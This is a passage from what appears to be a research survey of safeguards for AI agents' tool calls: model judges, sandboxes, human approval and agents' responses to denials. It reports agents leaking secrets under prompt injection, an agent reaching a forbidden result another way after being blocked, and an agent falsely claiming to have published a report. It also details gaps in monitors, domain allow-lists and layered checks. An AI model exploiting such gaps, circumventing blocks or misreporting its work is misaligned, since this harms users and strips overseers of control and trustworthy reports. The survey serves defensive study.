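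A stress test of such vague requests produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test, which covered 128 scenarios such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions labelled harmful, a miss rate of 81.0%, and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. For actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3%, which implies that 51 of the 115 misses bypassed it. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and the scenarios varied how clearly the user had authorised the action. The 81% therefore doesn't estimate everyday performance, but it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that judging consent is the hard part.

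Later tests used a revised classifier. In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while the testers, approving commands by hand, refused 13.6%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it the extra facts about its environment. The improvement held on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Anthropic published no new false-alarm rate with these results, so the classifier may also have begun blocking more harmless calls.

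OpenAI's figures come from Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The reviewer, a GPT-5.4 model, denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers included deletions and data tampering, that second figure fell to 90.2%, though they often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases weren't serious.

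OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% isn't strictly a false-alarm rate, because some users approve commands they haven't understood. The two companies' miss rates aren't comparable, since OpenAI measured its rates on synthetic cases and Anthropic measured its 17% on real ones.

In a comparison commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran the same 72 prompt injection scenarios against both products, ten times each. Against three Claude models, 0.09% of attacks succeeded with permission checks off and none succeeded in auto mode. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so that drop can't be attributed to the reviewer alone. The attacks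 had originally been optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

### Why most denials can be false alarms

Harmful calls are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong denials than right ones. Suppose 20 of 10,000 proposed calls are harmful, and a judge misses 10% of the harmful calls and denies 1% of the harmless ones. The judge stops 18 harmful calls but also denies about 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its denials prevent any harm.

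In general, let h be the share of calls that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of denials that are correct is

h(1 − m) / (h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f)

The formula shows why Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. On the same 10,000 calls, a judge with the error rates of Anthropic's first stage would stop about 19 harmful calls and deny about 850 harmless ones. A judge with the combined error rates of both stages would stop about 17 harmful calls and deny about 40 harmless ones.

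False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If an agent makes 200 reviewed calls and each harmless one has an independent 1% chance of denial, the chance of at least one false denial is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With a 0.4% chance of denial per call, it's still 55%. An agent that stopped at every denial would often fail to finish such a task, which is why both products let it look for another way to proceed.

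An operator can also reduce the number of harmless calls that reach the judge. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex ran 9,280 of them inside its sandbox without review, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 7 wrong denials in 720 reviewed calls, compared with about 100 if all 10,000 were reviewed. The 7 denials in the illustration could therefore all have been mistaken. This approach also depends on the sandbox preventing serious harm, because the reviewer never examines what happens inside it.

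### Single actions and whole tasks

A judge can be fairly accurate on individual actions and still do little for the safety of complete tasks. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guard models on both individual actions and complete tasks, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In the first test, the guards received a user's instruction, the state of the screen and a proposed action, and classified the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The best guard was right on 79.9% of 324 human-labelled actions.

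The second test used 45 complete tasks. The researchers kept ordinary instructions from OSWorld, a benchmark of real applications, but changed the environment so that a convenient shortcut would do damage, such as overwriting an unrelated file. Every task could still be completed safely. Without a guard, the agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. Adding the best guard reduced unsafe completions to 33.3%, from 17 tasks to 15, and left safe completions unchanged.

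This is partly because the guard did substantially worse on actions from these altered tasks than on the rest of the first test. A shortcut that overwrites a file can look like progress towards the user's goal, and the guard has to account for what else the file contains. Stopping an unsafe action also doesn't make the agent find the safe route, and the two tasks that the guard kept from ending unsafely didn't become safe successes.

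Checking whether a tool call matches the user's intent does not help when the user's request is itself harmful. For *SafePro*, Zhou, Jangam and colleagues (2026) wrote 275 professional tasks with a harmful element. One asks for a legal memo that plays down a client's violations of privacy law so that the firm can keep its fee. An agent that writes the memo is doing what the user asked with tools it is allowed to use, so a judge model could reject the tool calls only by applying a company rule or a general standard of harm.

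The share of these tasks that agents carried out unsafely ranged from 22.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 76.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhou and colleagues report encouraging improvements from safety prompts, classification by a language model and dedicated guard models, but conclude that more efficient methods are needed. The choice of judge also affected their scores. Three models assessed the same GPT-5-mini runs, using written criteria for each task, and rated 55.6%, 57.5% and 63.8% of them unsafe. A guard working during a task has no such criteria, so guards may well disagree more.

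### The agent's refusal habits

The best place for a judge can depend on the agent's model. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their own system on 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and system administration. They ran four models without a guard and with three versions of the guard. The first version assessed the agent's text to decide whether the tool could run. The second assessed the proposed call. The third also let the agent revise its plan after a denial. The table gives the percentage of unsafe tool executions.

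| Guard | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Assesses the text | 7.2 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Assesses the call | 5.2 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Assesses the call, with revision | 4.4 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

Assessing the text worked best for Claude and worst for the other three models. Verma and colleagues attribute this to Claude's tendency to refuse in words. When it does, it usually doesn't propose the call either, so its text is a good guide to its actions. The other models' text revealed little about what they were about to do. An operator who chose a guard for one model and then switched models could therefore lose much of the guard's benefit.

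The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the table makes it look, because the researchers tested statistical significance only for the four models together. Across the four models, assessing the call with revision was clearly better than no guard, but the difference between assessing the text and assessing the call could easily be due to chance. The guard's false-alarm rate was about 2% in every version. Task completion also stayed stable, although the paper reports it as about 71% in the text and between 34% and 38% in a chart.

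### Guards that predict consequences

Some harm occurs several steps after the action that makes it likely. For example, a household robot can safely put a pan on a lit stove, but it can cause a fire if it leaves the pan there. Predictive guardrails try to catch such cases with a world model, here a language model that predicts the consequences of a proposed action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined whether these predictions help.

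Let x be the situation so far, a the proposed action and P the safety rules. The world model W produces a prediction r, and a gate G turns this into a decision b:

r = W(x, a, P),  b = G(r)

The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without predictions. In the second, it could read a prediction and keep or change its action. In the third, the gate checked every eligible action and returned risky ones for revision. The same model normally served as both agent and predictor. The table shows the scores in that order, for digital work and for simulated household tasks. Higher scores are better.

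| Agent | Digital work: following safety rules | Digital work: task completion | Household: confirmed safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 73.4 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 84.4 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 24.2 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 70.1 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 20.0 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 62.5 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 84.2 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 28.9 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 75.1 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 83.3 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 22.0 → 26.0 |

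The paper's title fits the household tasks better than the digital ones. In digital work, the mandatory gate improved rule-following for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, though two of them completed noticeably fewer tasks. In the household, it helped Gemini considerably, but the other three did slightly or clearly worse. Optional predictions had no consistent effect in either setting. The gate also used 6.3 times as many tokens per task as the unguarded agent in digital work and 3.2 times as many in the household.

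Zhao and colleagues then tested seven models as predictors on recorded runs. Since most actions are harmless, a predictor could have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the risky ones. Predictions were also much less reliable for events further ahead, which a predictive guard is meant to catch.

Even correct predictions didn't always lead to safer actions. When agents consulted predictions during digital work, they changed their action about 90% of the time, but safety improved in at most 20% of the cases examined. Some of the safety gains persisted when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from making the agent reconsider, regardless of what the prediction contains. An interruption that uses much less compute might provide this part of the benefit, but that would need to be tested separately.

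### Whether a model should make the decision

The strongest reason to let a model allow or deny calls is that some mistakes can be recognized only by comparing the call with the user's request. At Anthropic, an employee once asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent proposed a role with full administrative control. A rule banning that role would also block administrators who sometimes need it. The classifier blocked the call because the role didn't match the request. A judge that misses 17% of such actions is still a considerable improvement for a user who would otherwise turn off all checks.

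Microsoft's reasons for not using models to judge tool calls were speed, repeatability and the ability to audit a decision. Models can also be deceived. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers got OpenAI's reviewer to approve commands that the user hadn't approved. They don't expect model reviewers to provide firm guarantees, and they don't rely on this one against an agent that hides its intentions, because the agent could make a harmful request look innocent.

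Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the judge's approval can do. Google's judge adds a condition to calls that ordinary permissions already allow. If it wrongly allows a call, the company is no worse off than without a judge, and if it wrongly denies one, some work fails. In Codex, the reviewer replaces the person who approves actions outside the sandbox, so a wrong approval lets a call past a boundary that would otherwise have stopped it. Both need a low false-alarm rate to be worthwhile, but the Codex reviewer also needs a low miss rate under attack, which is harder to establish with a fixed set of test cases.

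An operator can limit the damage from wrong approvals by adding fixed rules that override the judge, such as one that denies every upload outside the company. Claude Code has a weaker version of this, a category of "hard denies" that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. The category includes sending code or secrets to an outside service. But the classifier still has to recognise that a call belongs to the category, so it can approve a prohibited call by mistake.

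## Sandboxes, human approval and several checks together

Suppose a coding agent proposes the command `python3 setup.py` to install a project. A policy engine can check the command's text, but what the command does depends mostly on the script. A sandbox applies while the script runs, and stops it from opening forbidden files or connecting to forbidden addresses. A person asked to approve the command usually sees the same text that the policy engine checked.

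*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares what a policy engine and a sandbox can check in a small coding agent. The last column below adds a human approver whose approval screen shows only the proposed call.

| Proposed action | Policy engine | Sandbox | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file | The path in the call | Whether the file at that path is writable | The path in the call |
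| Send data to a service | The service's name and the data | The network address | The service's name and as much of the data as fits on the screen |
| Run a shell command | The command's text | The files and addresses that the command tries to reach | The command's text |

Only the sandbox works with the file that a path resolves to. The policy engine and the human approver have access to the contents of an outgoing message, but either may ignore them. Reviewing the agent's finished work doesn't make up for these limits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in the code it produces. A developer could read every changed line and still not learn that the agent had uploaded a file.

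### How a sandbox confines a tool

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox in Claude Code, which relies on features of the operating system. Commands can change files only in the project's folder. They can reach the internet only through a proxy program outside the sandbox, which connects to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. The same limits apply to every program that a command starts, including any that `setup.py` launches.

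The sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could upload any secret key it can read, and it could alter system files to gain network access if the file limit were missing.

A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in file tools and its connections to outside tools run directly on the user's machine, outside the sandbox used for shell commands. An operator can cover them by isolating the whole Claude Code process.

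Stronger isolation has its own drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, an agent for office work whose first version ran entirely in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine didn't start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. The isolation also kept out the software that companies use to detect break-ins.

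Lighter sandboxes can also interrupt an agent's work. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, describes one for the coding tool Cursor and notes that many ordinary build and test commands need unexpected permissions. A simple sandbox would block these commands.

### What users approve

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before every file change, shell command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a careful user would approve 97 of 100 proposed commands if 97 were harmless.

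Anthropic's study of paid testers, described earlier, is more informative. The testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, where people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier research on security warnings that found a similar effect. But testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start.

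The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic, which ran the study, also offers auto mode, the alternative to manual approval. Its data from real use agree with the study's results but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

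A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off, and about half of the tool's command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets almost any Python program run without approval.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions ran without review. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

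Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of the rejected plans were probably just poor engineering, but the difference suggests that people examine requests more closely when they understand what they are deciding.

Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. Watching and interrupting can catch an agent that is drifting from its task, but is much less useful against a single upload, which may finish before anyone notices.

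### Fewer requests, with more at stake

A sandbox makes many approvals unnecessary, because a command that can't reach anything important doesn't need permission. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones, according to Haugland. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 Codex actions, a user who approved actions by hand would have had to review only the 720 outside the sandbox.

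These figures aren't comparable because Anthropic counted prompts, Cursor counted stops, and OpenAI's illustration doesn't include the number of interruptions without a sandbox. All three companies were also describing their own products. The figures count only interruptions, so they don't show whether people examine the remaining requests more carefully.

Each remaining request matters more, because a mistaken approval can remove the sandbox's protection just when it is needed. According to OpenAI, a Codex user can approve one action or allow that type of action for the whole session.

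The same weakness exists in Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox's limits. Anthropic acknowledges that a tired user's click can lead this process to run a command without those limits. In the first version of Cowork, no component could grant such an exception. Anthropic considered a fixed boundary more suitable for Cowork because office workers often can't judge a shell command.

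### Why a second layer may not help

Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of harmful calls that two checks miss. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is m₁m₂, so two checks that each miss 10% would together miss 1%. In general,

P(both miss) = m₁ × P(second misses | first misses)

The last factor can be as high as 1. For example, if both checks approve anything sent to a trusted address, the second misses everything the first missed, and the pair still misses 10%.

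A guard model and a human approver can miss the same attack because both rely on the user's intentions. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps and an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeated trials. A guard comparing the call with the user's request would have found little wrong, since the request came from the user, and the employee might well have approved the call too. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach, or had no route to the outside address, would have prevented the transfer.

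A sandbox that checks only the destination of a connection can still let an agent leak data. Cowork's network proxy approved connections by domain, and its list included Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs. An outside report showed that planted instructions could therefore make the agent upload a user's files to someone else's account on those servers.

Anthropic concluded that a list of allowed domains is better understood as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows everything anyone can do there. The proxy now accepts only requests with the session's own credential, so an upload can't go to a different account.

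### One secret, five configurations

Singh and Srinivasa, of Suprep AI Labs, tested how such a gap can survive when several checks work together. Their agent carried out small software tasks, some of which required it to upload a status report to an approved service. In the attack tasks, text planted in the material it read told it to send a secret to one of two services, only one of them approved, or to change a protected file. The researchers compared five configurations:

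- The first had no checks.
- The second had a policy engine that blocked changes to protected files and requests to any service except the approved one.
- The third had a restrictive sandbox with no network connection and with protected files set to read-only.
- The fourth had both checks, plus a forwarding component outside the sandbox that delivered requests the policy engine had approved.
- The fifth added a content check that refused to forward requests containing lines from the file with the secret.

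The first set of tasks contained seven attacks and four benign tasks, and the second contained 18 attacks and 12 benign tasks. The researchers ran every task twice in each configuration, which gave 110 runs for the first set and 300 for the second.

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, first set | Benign success, first set | Harmful attack runs, second set | Benign success, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
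| No checks | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Policy engine | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with forwarding | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Both, with forwarding and content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm, but every benign task that needed an upload failed. Forwarding restored the uploads but also sent out secrets. The policy engine could read each request's contents, but its rule checked only the destination. The sandbox could not stop the requests because the forwarding component sent them from outside the sandbox.

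The second layer did help where it checked something the first did not. In the second set, the policy engine alone let through four disclosures and two changes to protected files. Adding the sandbox and forwarding stopped the file changes but not the disclosures, so approving the destination had in effect approved whatever the agent sent there. The content check stopped both disclosures in the first set, but in the second set it missed a disclosure in both runs of one task.

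The zeros for the sandbox are less conclusive than they look. Half of the attack runs in the first set did no harm even without checks, so some of the others may not have tested the sandbox at all. If no harm occurs in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 19% for 14 runs and 8% for 36. The real uncertainty is greater because the runs include repeats of the same tasks. The harness also refused some calls before they reached the sandbox, so the operating system's limits don't deserve all the credit.

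The agent used a single model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 running on a local machine. The company's researchers used their own forwarding component and wrote the tasks, which they had tried before. The attacks didn't adapt to the defences. The researchers haven't released the records, so outsiders can't recheck the results. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a commercial agent would leak a secret. But one delivered secret is enough to show that approving a destination doesn't guarantee that the contents sent there are safe.

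The same problem appeared when Singh and Srinivasa replaced their own checks with existing software. SafeAgents scans proposed calls and refers some of them to a model judge, while OpenShell provides a sandbox. In this 80-run experiment, the agent caused no observed harm with OpenShell alone, but it completed only two of four benign runs. With SafeAgents, OpenShell and forwarding together, the agent completed all four but delivered a secret in both runs of one attack. The scanner hadn't referred those calls, so the model judge never examined them.

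### Approving the contents

Singh and Srinivasa then tried a rule that approved particular messages as well as the destination. Let d be the destination of a request and b its contents. The rule is

allow(d, b) ⇔ d = d\* ∧ N(b) ∈ M

where d\* is the approved service, M is a short list of permitted messages, and N converts the contents to a standard form before the comparison. In the first version, N did nothing, so the contents had to match the list exactly.

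This strict rule stopped the secret from leaking in both attack runs, but it also rejected both harmless uploads. The rule required an actual line-break character, and the agent had written a backslash followed by the letter n, as the project's instructions showed.

In four new runs, N treated the different ways of writing a line break as equivalent. Both harmless uploads arrived and both attacks failed. The earlier work was therefore lost because of how the first rule handled formatting, and the contents could be checked without losing it.

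The researchers designed the second rule after seeing the first one fail, and it permitted only one fixed public message. A real status report changes from day to day, so nobody can list its exact wording in advance. An operator would need either a looser content check, which may miss disclosures, or labels that follow the secret through the agent's work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends tracking information because a sandbox controls whether an agent can obtain information but not how the agent uses it afterwards.

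### Counting what arrived

A log of blocked calls would have misrepresented these experiments. Such a log omits approved uploads that carry a secret, and the refusals it records may have stopped harmless work. In the SafeAgents experiment, 12 runs contained a denial only because the harness couldn't read the judge's answer. A later replay suggested that the judge had reached its 256-token limit before finishing. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it gave a readable verdict on all 18 inputs. The researchers left the 12 original runs unscored instead of counting them as successful protection.

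To measure harm independently of the checks, Singh and Srinivasa put a new secret token in each run, saved the requests that reached two test services, and compared the project's files before and after. They counted a run as harmful if the token reached either service, if the unapproved service received anything, or if a protected file changed.

Harm had to be measured separately from task success, because all 70 attack runs in the first set passed their task checks, including the 11 that did harm. The agent's own account was also unreliable. It claimed to have published the report after each of the four uploads that the strict content rule blocked.

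Their measurements also missed some harm. In a separate experiment of 72 runs, the detector initially found harm in two of the six attack runs protected only by the policy engine. When the saved data was examined more closely, it revealed secrets in two more, so the first count had made it look as if the policy engine stopped two attacks that in fact succeeded. The method can also miss a file that the agent changes and then restores, or data sent somewhere other than the test services.

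Even an accurate count of zero successful attacks doesn't show why the attacks failed. *The Same Zero* (2026) used a test agent that actually deleted files in a sandbox and recorded money transfers in a ledger. It compared two pairs of defences against 12 attacks, and no attack succeeded against either pair. One pair combined a warning in the prompt with keyword filtering. This pair depended partly on the model obeying the warning, and sharply reduced the agent's success at ordinary work. The other combined a check against the user's intent with fixed limits on each tool's arguments, which applied whatever the model proposed.

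## What agents do after a call is denied

When a policy engine denies a call, the harness normally puts a denial message in the prompt where the tool's result would have gone. The model generates its next action from a prompt that includes this message, so a denial can change what the agent does for the rest of the task, in addition to blocking the call.

Suppose the engine denies a refund. The agent can respond in several ways:

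- It can repeat the same call, which will fail again unless something else has changed.
- It can meet the missing requirement, for example by looking up the order first, and then make the call again.
- It can choose another permitted action, such as sending the refund to the original payment card.
- It can ask the user what to do.
- It can give up on the refund.

The right response depends on the reason for the denial. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 calls that LeanGuard's policies denied on τ²-bench by what would have fixed them. An earlier step or the customer's approval would have fixed 483, and a different tool or different arguments would have fixed 786. The agent should have dropped the remaining 344, because it had already done what it was trying to do or the policy ruled the action out. Researchers and developers have also reported agents that reached the forbidden result another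 way after being blocked.

### A refund without confirmation

Suppose part of a $120 order arrived broken, and the agent proposes `issue_refund(order="1047", amount=80)`. The shop's policy allows a refund only if the order belongs to the customer, total refunds stay within the $120 paid, and the customer has confirmed the refund. The first two conditions hold, but the agent hasn't asked for confirmation, so the engine denies the call and the payment service never receives it.

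With a bare denial, the agent learns only that the call didn't run. It might guess that the refund was too large and propose $60, which would fail for the same reason. An explained denial also identifies the rule the call broke and includes a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the refund".

The agent then asks the customer whether to refund $80 to the original card. The customer agrees on a confirmation screen that the application controls, and the engine records a confirmation for this order and amount. When the agent proposes the call again, all the conditions hold, so the engine allows it and marks the confirmation as used.

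Asking the customer can also interrupt an attack. Sankar and colleagues illustrate LeanGuard with an example in which a planted instruction leads the agent to try to charge the price difference on an exchange to an attacker's gift card. The engine denies the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. The agent then asks the customer, and the engine allows the exchange once the conditions hold.

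### Bare and explained denials

Sankar and colleagues tested whether explanations help by running the τ²-bench experiment described earlier with each kind of denial. They counted an action as recovered if the engine first denied it and the agent carried it out after meeting the missing requirement. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if explanations had no effect.

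| Measure | Bare denial | Explained denial | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 | not reported |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 | not reported |
| Recovered actions | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) | 0.02 |
| Task success | 68.9% | 70.9% | 0.13 |

The increase in recovered actions is statistically supported, but the increase in task success could be due to chance. Blocked calls fell substantially, but nearly half of the drop came from one model, Qwen3.5-2B, which went from 271 blocked calls to 144.

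The success rate without LeanGuard was 72.7%. The loss with bare denials is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the loss with explained denials could be (p = 0.21). Explained denials may still reduce success, since the best estimate is a loss of 1.8 percentage points. Most of the loss occurred in the retail tasks, where explaining denials raised success only from 65.3% to 66.0%.

The recovery rates look low partly because many denied actions couldn't be recovered in this sense. If an agent needed a different tool, for example, making the original call again was never the right response. But agents also wasted many attempts. In 30% of cases after a bare denial, the agent's next attempt at the action was the same call, which was denied again. Explanations reduced this to 22% and raised the share of denials followed by the same call with its requirement met from 4% to 7%.

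After a denial, agents solved about three quarters of the tasks in which they recovered an action and about 35% of those in which they recovered none. Each proportion was nearly the same for both kinds of denial. Some of the gap may exist because recoverable actions tend to occur in easier tasks.

A model also has to be capable enough to use an explanation. With or without explanations, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, repeated denied calls equally often and recovered five actions. The largest, with 27 billion, recovered ten actions with explanations and three without, but its task success fell from 75.9% to 71.2% when denials included explanations. That fall is probably due to chance, because each task ran only once with each kind of denial and the simulated customer could respond differently each time. The largest model solved 43 tasks without explanations that it failed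 with them, but in 35 of those failed runs no call was denied, so the model saw no explanation.

### Corrections from a guard model

LeanGuard's explanations come from fixed rules, but a guard model can write a correction that also takes the user's request into account. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 580 office and customer-service scenarios. Its guards look for invalid arguments, skipped steps and unnecessary calls. They might object if an agent creates a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. The agent receives a written correction and can try again up to twice. If it still fails, the guard blocks the call and alerts a person.

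With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guards turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and 2 of 429 successful ones into failures. Putting safety instructions in the prompt raised this model's score by only 0.4 points. Across six models, the guards raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points and always did better than the instructions.

The 19.9% recovery rate isn't comparable with LeanGuard's 9.1% because it is measured over failed scenarios, not denied actions. Naik and colleagues also didn't test denials without an explanation, so the gain may come from catching mistakes, regardless of what the message says. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the guard, helped create the scenarios and judged the results, which could favour the guards. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform.

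In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how to correct an agent's plan after the agent has read a planted instruction. Such a plan may mix the user's task with the attacker's, so blocking all of it also blocks the user's task. Their system, TRIAD, gives a guard model three possible verdicts. "Proceed" lets the call run, and "refuse" leads the agent to decline and end the task. "Update" returns written feedback on the user's goal, the agent's reasoning and the risk in the proposed action. The agent then revises its plan, and the guard checks the new version. If the agent uses up its attempts without approval, the call doesn't run.

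On the ASB benchmark, TRIAD reduced the average attack success rate from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised the success rate on users' tasks from 28.45% to 68.60%. The researchers also tested ToolSafe, an earlier system that returns a generic hint suggesting safer tool calls. The table shows averages for attacks planted in tool results, across the three agent models for which they report ToolSafe results.

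| Defence | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 31.9% |
| ToolSafe | 5.9% | 12.1% |
| TRIAD with ToolSafe's guard | 4.2% | 14.8% |
| TRIAD with its own guard | 6.6% | 72.7% |

All three defences stopped most of the attacks, but only TRIAD with its own guard let the agents complete most of the user's tasks. This is much stronger evidence for detailed feedback than LeanGuard's two-point gain, although it doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. TRIAD's guard was trained differently from ToolSafe's and could return the "update" verdict, so it may also have judged the plans better. The benefit was small for GPT-5.1, which already resisted most attacks. Its task success under the same attacks was 70.42% without a defence and 72.75% with TRIAD.

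### Warnings that an agent can override

A harness can block a call once and then allow it if the agent insists, which is a middle option between denying the call and not checking it. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested this option with a language for rules about the order and content of tool calls. The tasks use simple arithmetic tools. In one task, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and adds up the results. The rules come from a correct run and cover properties such as the order, number and arguments of the calls.

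The checker computes a compliance score for each run:

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

The researchers tested seven models, first with a checker that only scored finished runs, giving a 1 to any run that followed every rule, and then with two kinds of enforcement. In the "block-and-warn" setting, the harness blocks a call that breaks a rule and returns a warning. If the agent's next call is identical, the harness treats it as a deliberate override and runs it. In the "soft-block" setting, the agent cannot override a block, and the harness ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

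Agents rarely used the override, which meant repeating the identical call. They did so after about 2.4% of the roughly 135,000 warnings. The rate was highest (4.08%) for warnings about arguments given in the task description and lowest (0.16%) for warnings about choosing the wrong tool at a branch. Elkoussy and Perez say the agent "listened" in the other cases, but this means only that it didn't immediately repeat the call. It may have made a different call that also broke a rule. About 70% of the warnings went to one model, Gemma-4-26B, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how the other six behave.

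This AgentLTL rate is much lower than the 22% to 30% of LeanGuard denials that led to another denial of the same call, but it covers only the very next call after a denial. LeanGuard's figure is based on the agent's next attempt at the action, however much later that comes.

Warnings also made runs longer. Gemma-4-26B made about ten more calls per run with warnings than without, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about six more. The table shows how enforcement affected the models' scores.

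| Model | Compliance: no enforcement → warnings | Correct answers: no enforcement → warnings → soft-block |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 → 0.717 | 32.5% → 30.0% → 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 → 0.961 | 50.8% → 91.1% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 → 0.829 | 43.3% → 40.3% → 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 → 0.867 | 55.6% → 78.6% → 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 → 0.896 | 98.9% → 84.2% → 91.1% |
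| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 → 0.823 | 94.4% → 71.1% → 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 → 0.891 | 82.8% → 76.7% → 59.7% |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. Elkoussy and Perez also report that average accuracy rose by about two points, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved greatly. The other five models gave fewer correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had usually reached the right answer while breaking the ordering rules, so the warnings probably led it to abandon a method that worked. Whether that is a loss depends on the task. In arithmetic, the order may not matter if the answer is right, but an agent that recommends a drug should check for allergies first.

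Soft-block reduced accuracy for all seven models, since an agent can't correct its mistakes after a run ends early. Stopping partway can also cause harm in real work. If the harness ends a run after the agent cancels an order but before it issues the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money.

### Training on the checker's score

A warning affects one run. Training on the checker's score can change what the model proposes in later ones. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, by reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a higher reward more likely. For each training task, the model made 16 attempts, and each attempt earned the reward

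R = 0.5C + 0.25A + 0.25D

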